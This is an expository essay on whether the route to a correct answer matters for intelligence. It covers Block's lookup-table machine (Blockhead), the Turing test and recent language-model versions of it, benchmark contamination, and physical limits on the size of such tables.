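# Lookup tables, memorization and whether the route to a correct answer matters

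## Correct answers and the different ways of producing them

A system can answer a question correctly by working out the answer or by retrieving a stored one. Multiplication is the simplest case, since a product can be calculated or looked up in a table. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether this difference matters, and why. The question has also become a practical one for people who test AI models, because the test questions may have been in a model's training data.

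Suppose three systems accept a pair of whole numbers and print the product. The first, the small table, holds the 144 products from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and looks up the answer. The second, the calculator, uses the long multiplication taught in school, but it works out each single-digit product by repeated addition instead of recalling it, so it stores no products. The third, the large table, holds all 9,801 products from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99. The calculator computed every entry in advance, so the large table does no arithmetic when it answers.

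The small table, the large table and the calculator all print 56 for 7 × 8, and an observer can't tell from the answer which system produced it. The small table has no entry for 13 × 13. The calculator multiplies 13 by 3 to get 39 and by 10 to get 130, then adds the two to get 169. The large table also prints 169, and it keeps matching the calculator until someone tries 100 × 100, for which it has no entry.

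A system's route is the internal process by which it arrives at an answer. A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each possible input, within some range, with an output, so the system answers by finding the entry. In systems that learn, memorization means storing particular items from training so that the system can reproduce their answers. Generalization means answering correctly on items that the system did not store or see in training. A child who knows the multiplication tables up to 12 by heart and then works out 13 × 13 has generalized. A lookup table that contains an entry for 13 × 13 gets the same answer without generalizing. Many real routes combine recall and computation. The child, for example, recalls 3 × 3 and computes the rest.

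How well the small table multiplies depends on which questions matter. The domain of a test is the full set of questions its users want to draw a conclusion about. The table answers every question correctly if the domain is products up to 12 × 12, but it covers only 9 of the 8,100 pairs if the domain is products of two two-digit numbers. A fresh item is a question from the domain that cannot have appeared in the system's training, as 13 × 13 is for the child.

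A system's capacity is what it could do over a whole range of inputs, even if nobody asks it to and it isn't inclined to. Its competence is the underlying ability that a test is meant to reveal, as distinct from its answers on one occasion. For example, a teacher who asks a child for 7 × 8 mainly wants to know whether the child can multiply. The large table and the calculator have the same capacity up to 99 × 99, but whether they have the same competence is disputed.

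### The Turing test as a definition of intelligence

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test based only on answers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the usual version today, a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person. The machine may bluff, and in one of Turing's sample exchanges the respondent pauses for half a minute over 34957 + 70764 and then gives a total that is 100 too low. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent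 chance of making the correct identification after five minutes.

Turing considered the worry about rote answers. He noted that examiners already use a version of the imitation game, the oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Examiners hope that enough follow-up questions will expose rote learning, although they see only the candidate's answers.

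Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, now pass versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute conversations in which judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. In Finland, judges in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) identified the parties correctly in 17 of 36 games and wrongly in 16, about what guessing would give. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) report the one dissenting result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They object that earlier studies departed from Turing's instructions, and when they followed those instructions closely, only one participant mistook the machine for the human. They tested GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5, so their result is compatible with Jones and Bergen's.

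The meaning of a pass depends on how one interprets the test. On one interpretation, the test is an operational definition, which defines a term by a procedure for measuring it. The physicist P. W. Bridgman gave the classic statement of this idea in 1927, with length as his main example. He held that the concept of length is nothing more than the set of operations by which people determine lengths. Psychologists adopted the idea. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, gives the textbook case of a researcher who cannot measure anger directly, so measures loudness of voice or blood pressure and treats that as the operational definition of anger.

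The problem with defining a concept by a procedure is that the procedure can then never get the concept wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with emphasizing that, on the most extreme version of the view, there is no point in asking whether a method of measurement is valid. For example, if anger is defined as a loud voice, a person who is silent with rage does not count as angry.

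In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block objected that defining "intelligent" as "passes the Turing test" makes the test infallible. It would then be absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some extraneous reason. A machine that failed only because its teleprinter jammed would be unintelligent by definition.

Block's complaint probably doesn't apply to Turing himself. Jack Copeland (2004), in an introduction to Turing's paper, finds no textual evidence that Turing meant to define anything. Turing wrote of a "criterion" for thinking, and allowed that a machine might do something that should be called thinking and still be too unlike a person to win the game. On Copeland's reading, passing the test is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Block's complaint does apply to those who read the test as a definition,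 including the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956.

### From passing the test to having the capacity

Block works through repairs that keep the spirit of the definition, to give the view its best form. The first replaces passing with a disposition to pass. A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances. A glass sitting on a shelf is fragile, for example, because it would break if someone dropped it. A system that prints 56 by a lucky guess has answered correctly without being disposed to, and a system that would normally succeed can fail on one occasion. With this repair, we can again ask whether a particular pass or failure was misleading.

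The definition still depends on a human judge, who may mark down an intelligent machine for its machine-like style or be too generous to an unintelligent one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitates a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father" and returning a stock reply. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Sixty years later, judges in the Jones and Bergen experiments still chose ELIZA over the real human about 23% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. To avoid such errors, Block removes the judge from the definition. He grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could spell out what makes a reply "sensible" without relying on anyone's verdict. Conversational intelligence is then a disposition to reply sensibly to whatever the other party might type, whether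 or not they actually type it.

The last repair replaces disposition with capacity. To a first approximation, Block says, a disposition is a list of conditionals that link inputs to outputs:

- if input *i*₁ occurs, the system emits output *o*₁;
- if input *i*₂ occurs, the system emits output *o*₂; and so on.

A capacity needs a further condition in each line, about the inside of the system:

- if the system is in internal state *s*ₐ and input *i*ₐ occurs, it emits output *o*ₐ; and so on.

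A calculator with a blown fuse shows why the extra condition helps. It has no disposition to print 169 for 13 × 13, because it prints nothing whatever one types, but it still has the capacity, because it would print 169 if the fuse were intact. In people, the internal conditions include beliefs, desires and working organs of speech or movement. A paralysed person, or a clever person with reasons to play dumb, lacks the disposition to answer sensibly but still has the capacity.

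The Jones and Bergen experiment offers a rough parallel. GPT-4.5 scored 73% when the researchers instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona and 36% when they didn't. The model was the same in both conditions, so the lower figure understates what it could do. The parallel is only rough because the instruction is part of the input, whereas Block's extra conditions are internal. According to UC San Diego, Bergen also concludes from the result that the models can appear human but are perhaps less able to figure out what that would take.

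Replacing disposition with capacity turns the definition into a form of behaviorism about intelligence, in which the right behavioral capacity is enough for intelligence, whatever produces it. Block developed this version to attack it, using an imagined machine, later known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation entirely by table lookup.

### Benchmarks and contamination

Developers of language models mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. The score is usually the share a model gets right. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives as examples MMLU, which has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Developers often publish these scores next to human ones and suggest that the model equals or beats graduates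 or specialists.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a score like this can measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the broader domain of similar questions. The two can differ widely for the small table. Its accuracy is 100% on a quiz of twenty products, none above 12 × 12, but about 1.5% over all pairs up to 99 × 99.

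A careful tester would avoid that mistake by drawing the twenty questions at random from all 9,801. But suppose the questions leak, and somebody builds a table with just those twenty products in it. The table scores 100% but can't answer any other question. This problem is called contamination, which means that test items, or close variants of them, are present in a model's training data. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to a student finding the answer key online and copying from it.

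Contamination is often accidental, because training data come largely from the web, which also contains benchmark files and blog posts and teaching materials that work through the same problems. Some developers also train on benchmark items deliberately to climb a leaderboard. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of an item as contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes training questions that come from the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. Training on such questions is hard to distinguish from ordinary study, so the term is more useful if limited to test items and their close variants. Even in this narrower sense, contamination affects prominent tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, described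 a standard test of programming ability as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a replacement.

### Three views of the route

Behaviorism about intelligence is one version of the view that how a system produces correct answers is irrelevant to whether it has the competence. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all essential ways like a speaker of a language would have as good a claim as any human to implicit knowledge of that language, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

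The constitutive view holds that having a competence partly consists in producing answers by the right kind of route. Block defends this view for intelligence under the name psychologism, which holds that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing behind it. Two systems could therefore agree in every actual and possible response while only one of them was intelligent. He gives the example of a person who understands only English and has memorized responses in Chinese, whose replies may be excellent but reflect someone else's intelligence. Both attitudes appear in the debate over language models. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes two extreme positions, one holding that success on cognitive tasks entails cognitive capacities, and the other that no amount of success does, because the models achieve it in the wrong way.

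According to the predictive view, the route to an answer matters only because it helps predict performance on other questions. Testers never ask every question in a domain worth testing. An examiner who learns about the answer key discounts the mark only because it no longer indicates how the student would do on other questions. Someone who holds this view can agree with the behaviorist about what competence is and still want to look inside the system.

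The three views disagree about the large table. If the route is irrelevant, the table can multiply numbers up to 99 as well as the calculator can. On the constitutive view, it may not be able to multiply at all, even though it gives 9,801 correct answers. On the predictive view, knowing that it is a table is useful because the user can then expect it to fail on 100 × 100, but a user who will never need a number that large has no reason to prefer the calculator.

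## Block's table machine and the argument built on it

The idea of a machine that converses by lookup is older than Block's paper. In 1956, introducing a collection called *Automata Studies*, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy used it to illustrate a disadvantage of the definition of thinking they attributed to Turing. They wrote that someone could in principle design a machine that looks up its reply to every possible input in a "dictionary", taking into account what had gone before. With a suitable dictionary, the machine would satisfy the definition but would not fit our usual idea of thinking. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that Shannon and McCarthy wanted a definition to involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses".

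In his introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland notes that several philosophers later rediscovered this objection and that most people now credit it to Block. Block sketched a version of the machine in 1978 in *Troubles with Functionalism*, a paper about the view that causal roles define mental states. He gave the full argument three years later in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Other writers named the machine Blockhead.

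### Why the older objections were not enough

Block argues against a definition of intelligence that he reached by repairing the Turing test, which he calls the neo-Turing Test conception. It equates conversational intelligence with the capacity to give a sensible sequence of verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli, so the capacity is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, so a dull person has it as much as a brilliant one.

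Philosophers already had three well-known objections to behaviorism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that what people do depends on several mental states at once. Someone who wants an ice cream cone may not grasp one that is held out, because they suspect it contains axle grease or would rather not owe anyone a favor. So wanting a cone can't just be a disposition to grasp one when it is offered. Hilary Putnam had imagined perfect actors who feel pain but never show it, and others who show every sign of pain but feel none. Finally, a paralyzed person can be in pain without any disposition to wince or cry out.

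Block accepts that these objections defeat behaviorist accounts of pain and desire, but he thinks they are much weaker against the definition of intelligence. The definition mentions only capacity, so it already allows for people who are paralysed or playing dumb. The example of the actor who feels no pain is harder to adapt to intelligence. Someone who badly wants to seem in pain can do so without being in pain, but it is much less clear how a system without intelligence could pass for intelligent in every conversation anyone might start, because pretending that well would seem to take intelligence.

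*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) illustrates this intuition by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. It makes sense to say that Peter is faking a cold, because a cold is a hidden cause of coughing, but not that Pietro, who has just talked for an hour in perfect Italian, is only pretending to be fluent. If intelligence is like fluency, nobody can show all the signs of it without having it. To refute the definition, Block therefore needed a new kind of example, something with the full capacity to converse but no intelligence.

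### How the machine works

Block starts with typable strings, his term for any series of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less. There are finitely many of them, because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and a typist can press them only so many times in an hour.

Block calls one of these strings sensible if it reads as a conversation in which at least one party always replies sensibly. If the judge starts and the parties alternate sentences, the even-numbered sentences have to be reasonable replies, while the odd-numbered ones can be anything. The standard is loose enough that nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the judge types "Let's see you talk nonsense".

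A very large and clever team with plenty of time and money could, in principle, write out the whole list. Block expects that the programmers would have to imagine one definite person to make the replies convincing, and he suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions. They record the finished list on tape. From then on the machine only has to compare strings of letters:

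1. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one of them at random and prints its second sentence, B.
2. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.
3. The machine continues in the same way until the hour is up.

Here are the openings of four strings that such a list might contain.

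| String | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Do you like opera? | I prefer bingo. | Why bingo? | Nobody sings at it. |
| Q | Do you like opera? | I prefer bingo. | That's a pity. | My sister thinks so too. |
| R | Do you like opera? | Only the short ones. | Why bingo? | Who mentioned bingo? |
| S | Is it raining? | I can't see a window. | Never mind. | I don't. |

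Suppose the judge asks, "Do you like opera?" Strings P, Q and R all begin this way. The machine happens to pick Q and prints "I prefer bingo." The judge then asks, "Why bingo?" String Q no longer fits, so the machine searches the full list again for strings that begin with all three sentences so far. It finds P and prints "Nobody sings at it." String R also contains "Why bingo?" but gives a different answer, because bingo hasn't come up earlier in that conversation. The machine can therefore give replies that fit the conversation without keeping track of any topic, because it searches for the entire exchange so far. The real list would also contain a continuation for everything else the judge might have typed instead of "Why bingo?", including gibberish.

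Block also describes a version that searches a tree. The programmers list every opening the judge might type, A₁ to Aₙ, and write one reply to each, B₁ to Bₙ. Under each reply they list everything the judge might type next, with one reply to each, and so on. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) quote a later retelling, in which the aunt is called Bubbles. In that version, the judge's opening, including its typos, is A₂₃₉₈. The machine prints B₂₃₉₈ and looks for the judge's next message among the entries below it.

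The tree avoids a lot of duplication, but it makes the machine more predictable. In the opera example, the programmers would have to choose between "I prefer bingo" and "Only the short ones", and every judge who opened with that question would get the same reply. McDermott points out that the judges therefore must not compare their conversations. He adds that the machine can now find its place in the tree from the judge's messages alone, since they determine everything it has printed.

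McDermott also points out that Aunt Bertha would probably need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge would become suspicious of a machine that took equally long over both. The programmers can deal with this by storing a time for each character along with the reply. The machine would then seem to think harder about the division, although it does no arithmetic in either case.

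Block thinks the same method would work for behavior in general. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such pictures at a given grain, so there are only finitely many series of them in an hour. Programmers could in principle list a response to every series and build a robot that acted as intelligently as a person in every situation. Nobody would call a creature unintelligent just because its eyes worked this way, so Block concludes that a definition of intelligence based on all of a system's behavior fails in the same way as one based on conversation.

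### The argument in steps

The argument against the definition has three premises:

1. If conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any verbal input, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. There could be a table machine with that capacity.
3. The table machine would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore, conversational intelligence is not the capacity to respond sensibly to any verbal input.

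The argument's focus on capacity matters because, as Shieber points out, a much simpler example refutes the claim that anything which produces sensible replies on some occasion is intelligent. Monkeys hitting keys at random have a tiny chance of typing plausible answers for an hour. But they lack the capacity to answer sensibly, since they would almost certainly fail if the judge typed anything else. The table machine would succeed whatever the judge typed.

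Premise 1 states the definition. Premise 2 requires only that the machine be logically possible. Block thinks this is enough because the definition is a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception refutes such a claim. The table's size raises separate questions, as does an amended definition that tries to exclude the machine because of its size. Copeland concludes that the machine does not refute the claim that whatever passes the test in the actual world thinks, which is the only claim he takes Turing to make.

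One might still doubt that the machine has the capacity, because its table covers only an hour. Block replies that people have a limit too, since few could keep up a Turing test for ninety years and none could for five hundred. A critic can answer that people stop because they get bored or die, whereas their ability to understand and answer sentences has no built-in limit. Similarly, the calculator from the opening example could multiply numbers of any length if it had enough memory, while the large table would still stop at 99 × 99. Block concedes that people probably do have an unlimited capacity in this idealized sense and that his machine doesn't. But he says that to describe that capacity, one has to separate the mechanisms that process language from memory, motivation and emotion. That means theorizing about what goes on inside, which behaviorists wanted to avoid.

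The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Block supports it mainly by describing the machine, and then expects readers to agree that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". McDermott says that almost everyone who hears the argument does agree, although he himself argues that nobody can rule out that the machine is intelligent.

Psychologism holds that two systems with exactly the same behavior can differ in intelligence, so the argument for it requires a further step. Block admits that his machine doesn't quite show this, because nothing guarantees that its replies match those of any real person. He therefore lets the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would type. The aunt and the table then give the same replies to every possible message, but only the aunt is intelligent, so Block locates the difference in the processing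 that produces the replies.

### Whose intelligence the machine displays

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. He rejects the objection that one could say this of any program. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it went on to show would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if they owe it largely to their parents' efforts. The table machine is different because somebody on the team thought of each particular reply, so the credit for a clever pun goes to the programmer who came up with it.

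In this respect the machine resembles a two-way radio. A radio with an intelligent person at the other end also gives sensible replies, and nobody credits the radio with the intelligence. But the radio has no capacity of its own to reply, because the person has to hear each question before answering. The table machine's programmers never receive the judge's messages, and the machine would answer just as well if they were all dead by the time of the test. The radio is therefore not a counterexample to the definition, but the table machine is if premise 3 is true.

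Another objection is that Block is giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. People normally judge intelligence by what someone can say and do, so requiring certain inner workings seems to add a condition. Block answers with a chess story, which the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true. Jones plays two of the world's best grandmasters at once, moving second in one game and first in the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, copies the second's reply against the first, and so on until the games end. Both sides of each game look brilliant, but anyone who learns of the trick, which Jones got from a comic book, will stop thinking of him as a genius. People can reach that conclusion without changing what they mean by "intelligent", so Block infers that the ordinary concept already allows for performances that mislead because they echo someone else's intelligence.

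Block adds a point from Putnam about words for natural kinds, such as "gold" or "tiger". Something can look like a typical example of a kind and still not belong to it, as fool's gold does. A chemist who says that a shiny yellow lump isn't gold has not redefined the word.

The chess story shows that a brilliant performance can be misleading, but a defender of the definition can accept that. Without a second grandmaster, Jones would have no good moves to make, so he lacks the capacity to play at that level. He is more like the radio than the table machine, which needs no help once the programmers have finished. The story therefore works better as a reply to the charge of redefinition than as support for premise 3.

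Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because it does so little to produce its replies, not because other people thought of them, as the talk of echoes and borrowed intelligence might suggest. The programmers' work explains why the replies seem intelligent. In a footnote, Block imagines that the same machine came into existence through a cosmic accident, with no programmers. Nobody would have thought of the bingo joke, and the machine would have no one else's intelligence to echo. Block holds that it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort".

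The footnote makes clear that, on Block's view, what matters about a route is how the system produces its answers, not how it came to work that way. The large multiplication table got its entries from a calculator that worked out every product. If chance had produced the same entries, the table would still answer 13 × 13 by finding the entry and printing 169. Applied to the table, Block's reasoning implies that its history makes no difference to whether it can multiply. The same reasoning answers a possible objection to his argument for psychologism. Aunt Bertha and the machine that copies her differ in their histories as well as in their processing, so someone could otherwise have attributed the whole difference between them to history.

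### What if people turned out to be such machines?

A critic might ask Block what he would say if he learned that people, including him, answer by searching a list of stored conversations. He had dealt with a similar challenge in *Troubles with Functionalism*, where he doubted that a robot would have conscious experiences if a crowd of little men in its head did the work of its brain. There he imagined an X-ray showing thousands of trained fleas in his own skull. In both papers he compares the question to asking someone who doubts that God exists what they would say if they turned out to be God. An atheist can agree that God would exist in that case and still be an atheist.

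Block admits that he isn't sure what he would say about human intelligence if people really turned out to be string-searchers. On some theories, the word "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing goes on in people. If such a theory were correct, he says, he would in that case have to accept that his machine was intelligent. But in a footnote he suggests that a string-searcher falls below a minimum that the word requires. He compares this to tigers, which could perhaps turn out to be automata but couldn't turn out to be ideas.

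Either way, the possibility threatens Block's conclusion only if people might work like this, and he thinks there is overwhelming evidence that they don't. For example, a reader of his paper can easily think of objections to it. If people were string-searchers, someone would have had to record both Block's words and the reader's reply long ago and put them in the reader's brain. He adds that even the crude experiments of cognitive psychologists provide strong evidence against the idea.

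### A claim about what intelligence is not

Block's psychologism allows that beings with minds built differently from ours can be intelligent, and he illustrates this with another story about Martians. Humans meet them, learn their languages, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish their articles in scientific journals. The two species behave indistinguishably. Then psychologists from both sides find that the underlying mechanisms are very different, as if two engineers had made different choices at every stage of a design. One engineer might have built a system that reasons directly with English sentences, while the other had it first translate the sentences into an artificial logical language, which takes extra work but makes the rules of reasoning simpler. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent.

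Block counts the Martians as intelligent but not the table machine, though both process information differently from humans. His position is consistent because he claims only that at least one kind of processing, the table machine's, can't produce intelligent behavior. This allows intelligent behavior to come from more than one kind of processing, so his argument gives no reason to deny that a computer is intelligent merely because it works differently from a brain.

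According to Block, the table machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing. He suggests that this richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and says he wishes he could say more. But he doesn't think he needs to, because one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition to offer.

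The comparison is fair as long as everyone agrees about the example. Nobody thinks that paper clips are alive, and most people agree that the table machine isn't intelligent. But pointing to the missing richness doesn't answer a critic who rejects premise 3, because Block hasn't said what richness is or how much of it a system needs. This also makes it hard to apply his argument to a system that looks up some answers and works out the rest.

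Block's own later examples run into this problem. Near the end of the paper, he describes a robot whose computer contains a complete theory of a particular person's psychology. The robot answers questions by deducing what that person would have said. Block suggests that the robot may not be thinking, only working out the results of someone else's thinking. Shieber finds this hard to distinguish from the philosopher John Searle's claim, which Block rejects, that manipulating symbols is never enough for a mind. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that the passage went too far. The robot's processing is far from elementary, so the fault Block found in the table machine can't be what is wrong with the robot.

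## How large the table would have to be, and what follows

Block's argument requires a table that covers every conversation someone could type in an hour, and he estimates its size. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

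The tree version is smaller because it stores one reply to each message instead of every sensible reply. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, only those 50 multiply the possibilities, which leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. But both figures are too low for the machine Block needs, which must also store replies to any nonsense the judge might type.

McDermott limits each of the judge's messages to 500 characters, drawn from 94 visible characters plus the space, which gives 95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸, possible messages. Most of these are gibberish, so he then restricts the judge mainly to the 10,000 most common English words, with a little room for names and punctuation, which cuts the number to about 3 × 10³⁶⁷. The machine needs a reply to each of these messages for the judge's first turn alone. By McDermott's figures, the observable universe contains about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, cubes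 about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, so the replies for the first turn would not fit in it even at one reply per Planck volume.

McDermott puts the size of the tree at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ for fifty exchanges. His figure is only approximate, since multiplying the exponent 367 by 50 gives 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. He also leaves out the timing of the judge's typing. The tree would be larger still if the judge could type the same line twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was which.

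Block suggests some ways to save memory, such as holding the test in Basic English, which has only 850 words. Cutting the vocabulary from 10,000 words to 850 reduces the exponent in the tree's size by about a quarter, which would still leave McDermott's tree with more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ nodes. Block also suggests adding some of ELIZA's tricks. McDermott considers a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. The complete tree needs a separate branch for every name, while a program with a slot for the name needs only one. He argues that no short list of such tricks would shrink the tree enough. Programmers would have to make the machine handle grammar, meaning and changes of topic, and then it would no longer be obvious that the machine was unintelligent. Block concedes that the tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

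### How long a table could keep talking

*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) uses the physical limits on storing information to work out how long a conversation a table of fixed size could cover.

Suppose that a conversation carries β bits of information per second. Each bit doubles the number of different conversations there could have been, so after *t* seconds there are about 2ᵝᵗ of them. A spherical store of radius *r* holds α*r*³ bits, where α is the number of bits that fit in a sphere of radius 1. The table needs at least one bit for each conversation, so 2ᵝᵗ can't be larger than α*r*³. Taking logarithms gives the longest test the table can pass:

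*t* = log₂(α*r*³) / β

Shieber calculates β by assuming one bit per character, roughly how unpredictable English text is, with five characters to a word and 200 words a minute. That comes to 1,000 bits a minute, or 16.7 a second. He sets α at one bit per Planck volume, far more than any real device could hold. He gives the universe a radius of 6.9 billion light-years, half the distance light could have travelled since the big bang. A store of that size would hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, and dividing it by 16.7 bits a second gives about 37 seconds.

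Each extra second of conversation multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2¹⁶·⁷, or about 100,000, so the table has to be about 100,000 times as large. The length of the test therefore grows only with the logarithm of the storage. In Shieber's calculation, a universe ten times as old would have 1,000 times the volume, but this would add only 0.6 seconds to the test.

A store as large as the universe would also be useless in practice, because a signal would take billions of years to cross it. Shieber therefore limits the radius to the distance light travels during the test. A test of 37 seconds allows a radius of 37 light-seconds, but a store of that size can cover a test of only 27 seconds, which requires a smaller radius. Repeating the calculation a few times gives a limit of 27.1 seconds, which no longer depends on the age of the universe.

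| Store | Longest test | Words exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The size Shieber assigns the universe, ignoring signal time | 37 seconds | 122 |
| The largest that a signal can cross during the test | 27 seconds | 90 |
| The same, with capacity limited by surface area | 18 seconds | 60 |
| The size of the Earth | 25 seconds | 84 |
| One mile in radius | 23 seconds | 77 |
| One mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds | 19 |

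The third row uses a result from quantum gravity research that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume. Only the last row uses a storage density that engineers might recognize. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits only the last row.

The limits in words are more reliable than the limits in seconds, because Shieber uses a speaking rate and a judge in a Turing test types. At 40 words a minute, 122 words take about three minutes. The tree also needs to branch only on the judge's words, so the time the machine spends replying doesn't make the tree larger. If a store the size of the universe could somehow answer at once, it might last through a five-minute typed test like Jones and Bergen's, provided the judge kept to ordinary English.

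But Block's definition requires a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. Suppose the judge types 93 random characters, which a slow typist could do in half a minute, and asks the machine to repeat them. There are more such strings than bits in Shieber's universe-sized store, and each needs a different reply.

For an hour of conversation, Shieber's rate gives 60,000 bits and about 10¹⁸⁰⁶² possible conversations, close to McDermott's figure although the two started from different assumptions. Errors in the physics would also make little difference. In his earlier paper, Shieber supposes that the universe might hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, about 1,000 orders of magnitude more than he estimates in that paper. Even then, the table could cover less than five minutes of conversation at speaking speed.

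### Whether physical impossibility matters

Block can accept all of these numbers, since he needs the machine to be only logically possible. A defender might reply that the definition may be a basic principle of psychology, which needs to hold only under the actual laws of nature. Block answers that the machine would break laws of physics, not of psychology. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, physics would be different but human psychology might be the same. He also imagines a world where people think just as they do here, but matter is infinitely divisible and creatures the size of electrons record the strings. The table machine could exist in that world, so the definition would be false there even though every law of human psychology held. Block concludes that the definition can't be one of those laws. Someone who thinks that psychological laws depend on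 physical ones could deny his assumption that psychology could stay the same while physics changed this much.

Block also suggests that the machine might be physically possible, because the physics of the time didn't rule out infinitely divisible matter. Shieber replies that the limit based on surface area holds however finely matter can be divided. Block's suggestion is therefore probably wrong, but his main reply doesn't depend on it.

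The size of the table matters more if Turing was making a claim only about the actual world, as Copeland holds. In a 2009 paper that McDermott quotes, Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that a table too large to exist is relevant only if Turing meant to define thinking. Police can rely on fingerprints even though two people with identical prints are conceivable, and an examiner can likewise disregard a table that could never exist. McDermott says he doesn't see what difference possible worlds make.

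*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) instead uses the table to respond to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that no computer could do everything a human mind does. Aaronson points out that a table of all conversations up to some length is finite, so some program could in principle pass the test. Anyone who thinks computers can't pass must therefore argue about the resources they would need. They could speculate that any program able to pass needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that no program does much better than the table. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this in 2011. Language models that pass five-minute tests while running in ordinary data centers are now good evidence against it, at least for conversations of that length.

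Aaronson also discusses a common reply to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. Critics say readers picture something like a giant table, whereas a rulebook of realistic size would have to contain concepts and ways of reasoning. Aaronson notes that, on this view, a huge table would have no mind, while a program with the same behavior would have one because its size was limited. He finds the idea interesting but is reluctant to take a position.

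The view is easier to accept if a program's small size is only evidence of how it works. A small program has no room to store an answer to every question, so it must work out many of the answers. But size alone doesn't make a table unintelligent. An intelligent program would presumably remain as intelligent if someone added a vast amount of unused data to it.

### Definitions that rule the table out

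Another response is to change the definition of intelligence. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each added step multiplies the work, perhaps by ten. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed an amendment that this view suggests, defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts such an explosion.

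Block first replies that the amendment sets a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who accepts it has accepted psychologism, the view he defends. He then asks what "averts" means. If postponing the explosion until the test is over is enough, his machine or a slimmed-down version of it might qualify. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also rely on methods that eventually lead to one.

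Block's last objection is that the amendment is ad hoc, so nobody can rule out another counterexample. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body to work out what that person's fingers would type. It solves the same equations over and over, so it can keep going without an exponential explosion. He thinks the computer isn't intelligent, since it only calculates the paths of particles. This is much less obvious than it is for the table, because the computer models everything that goes on in a thinking person's brain.

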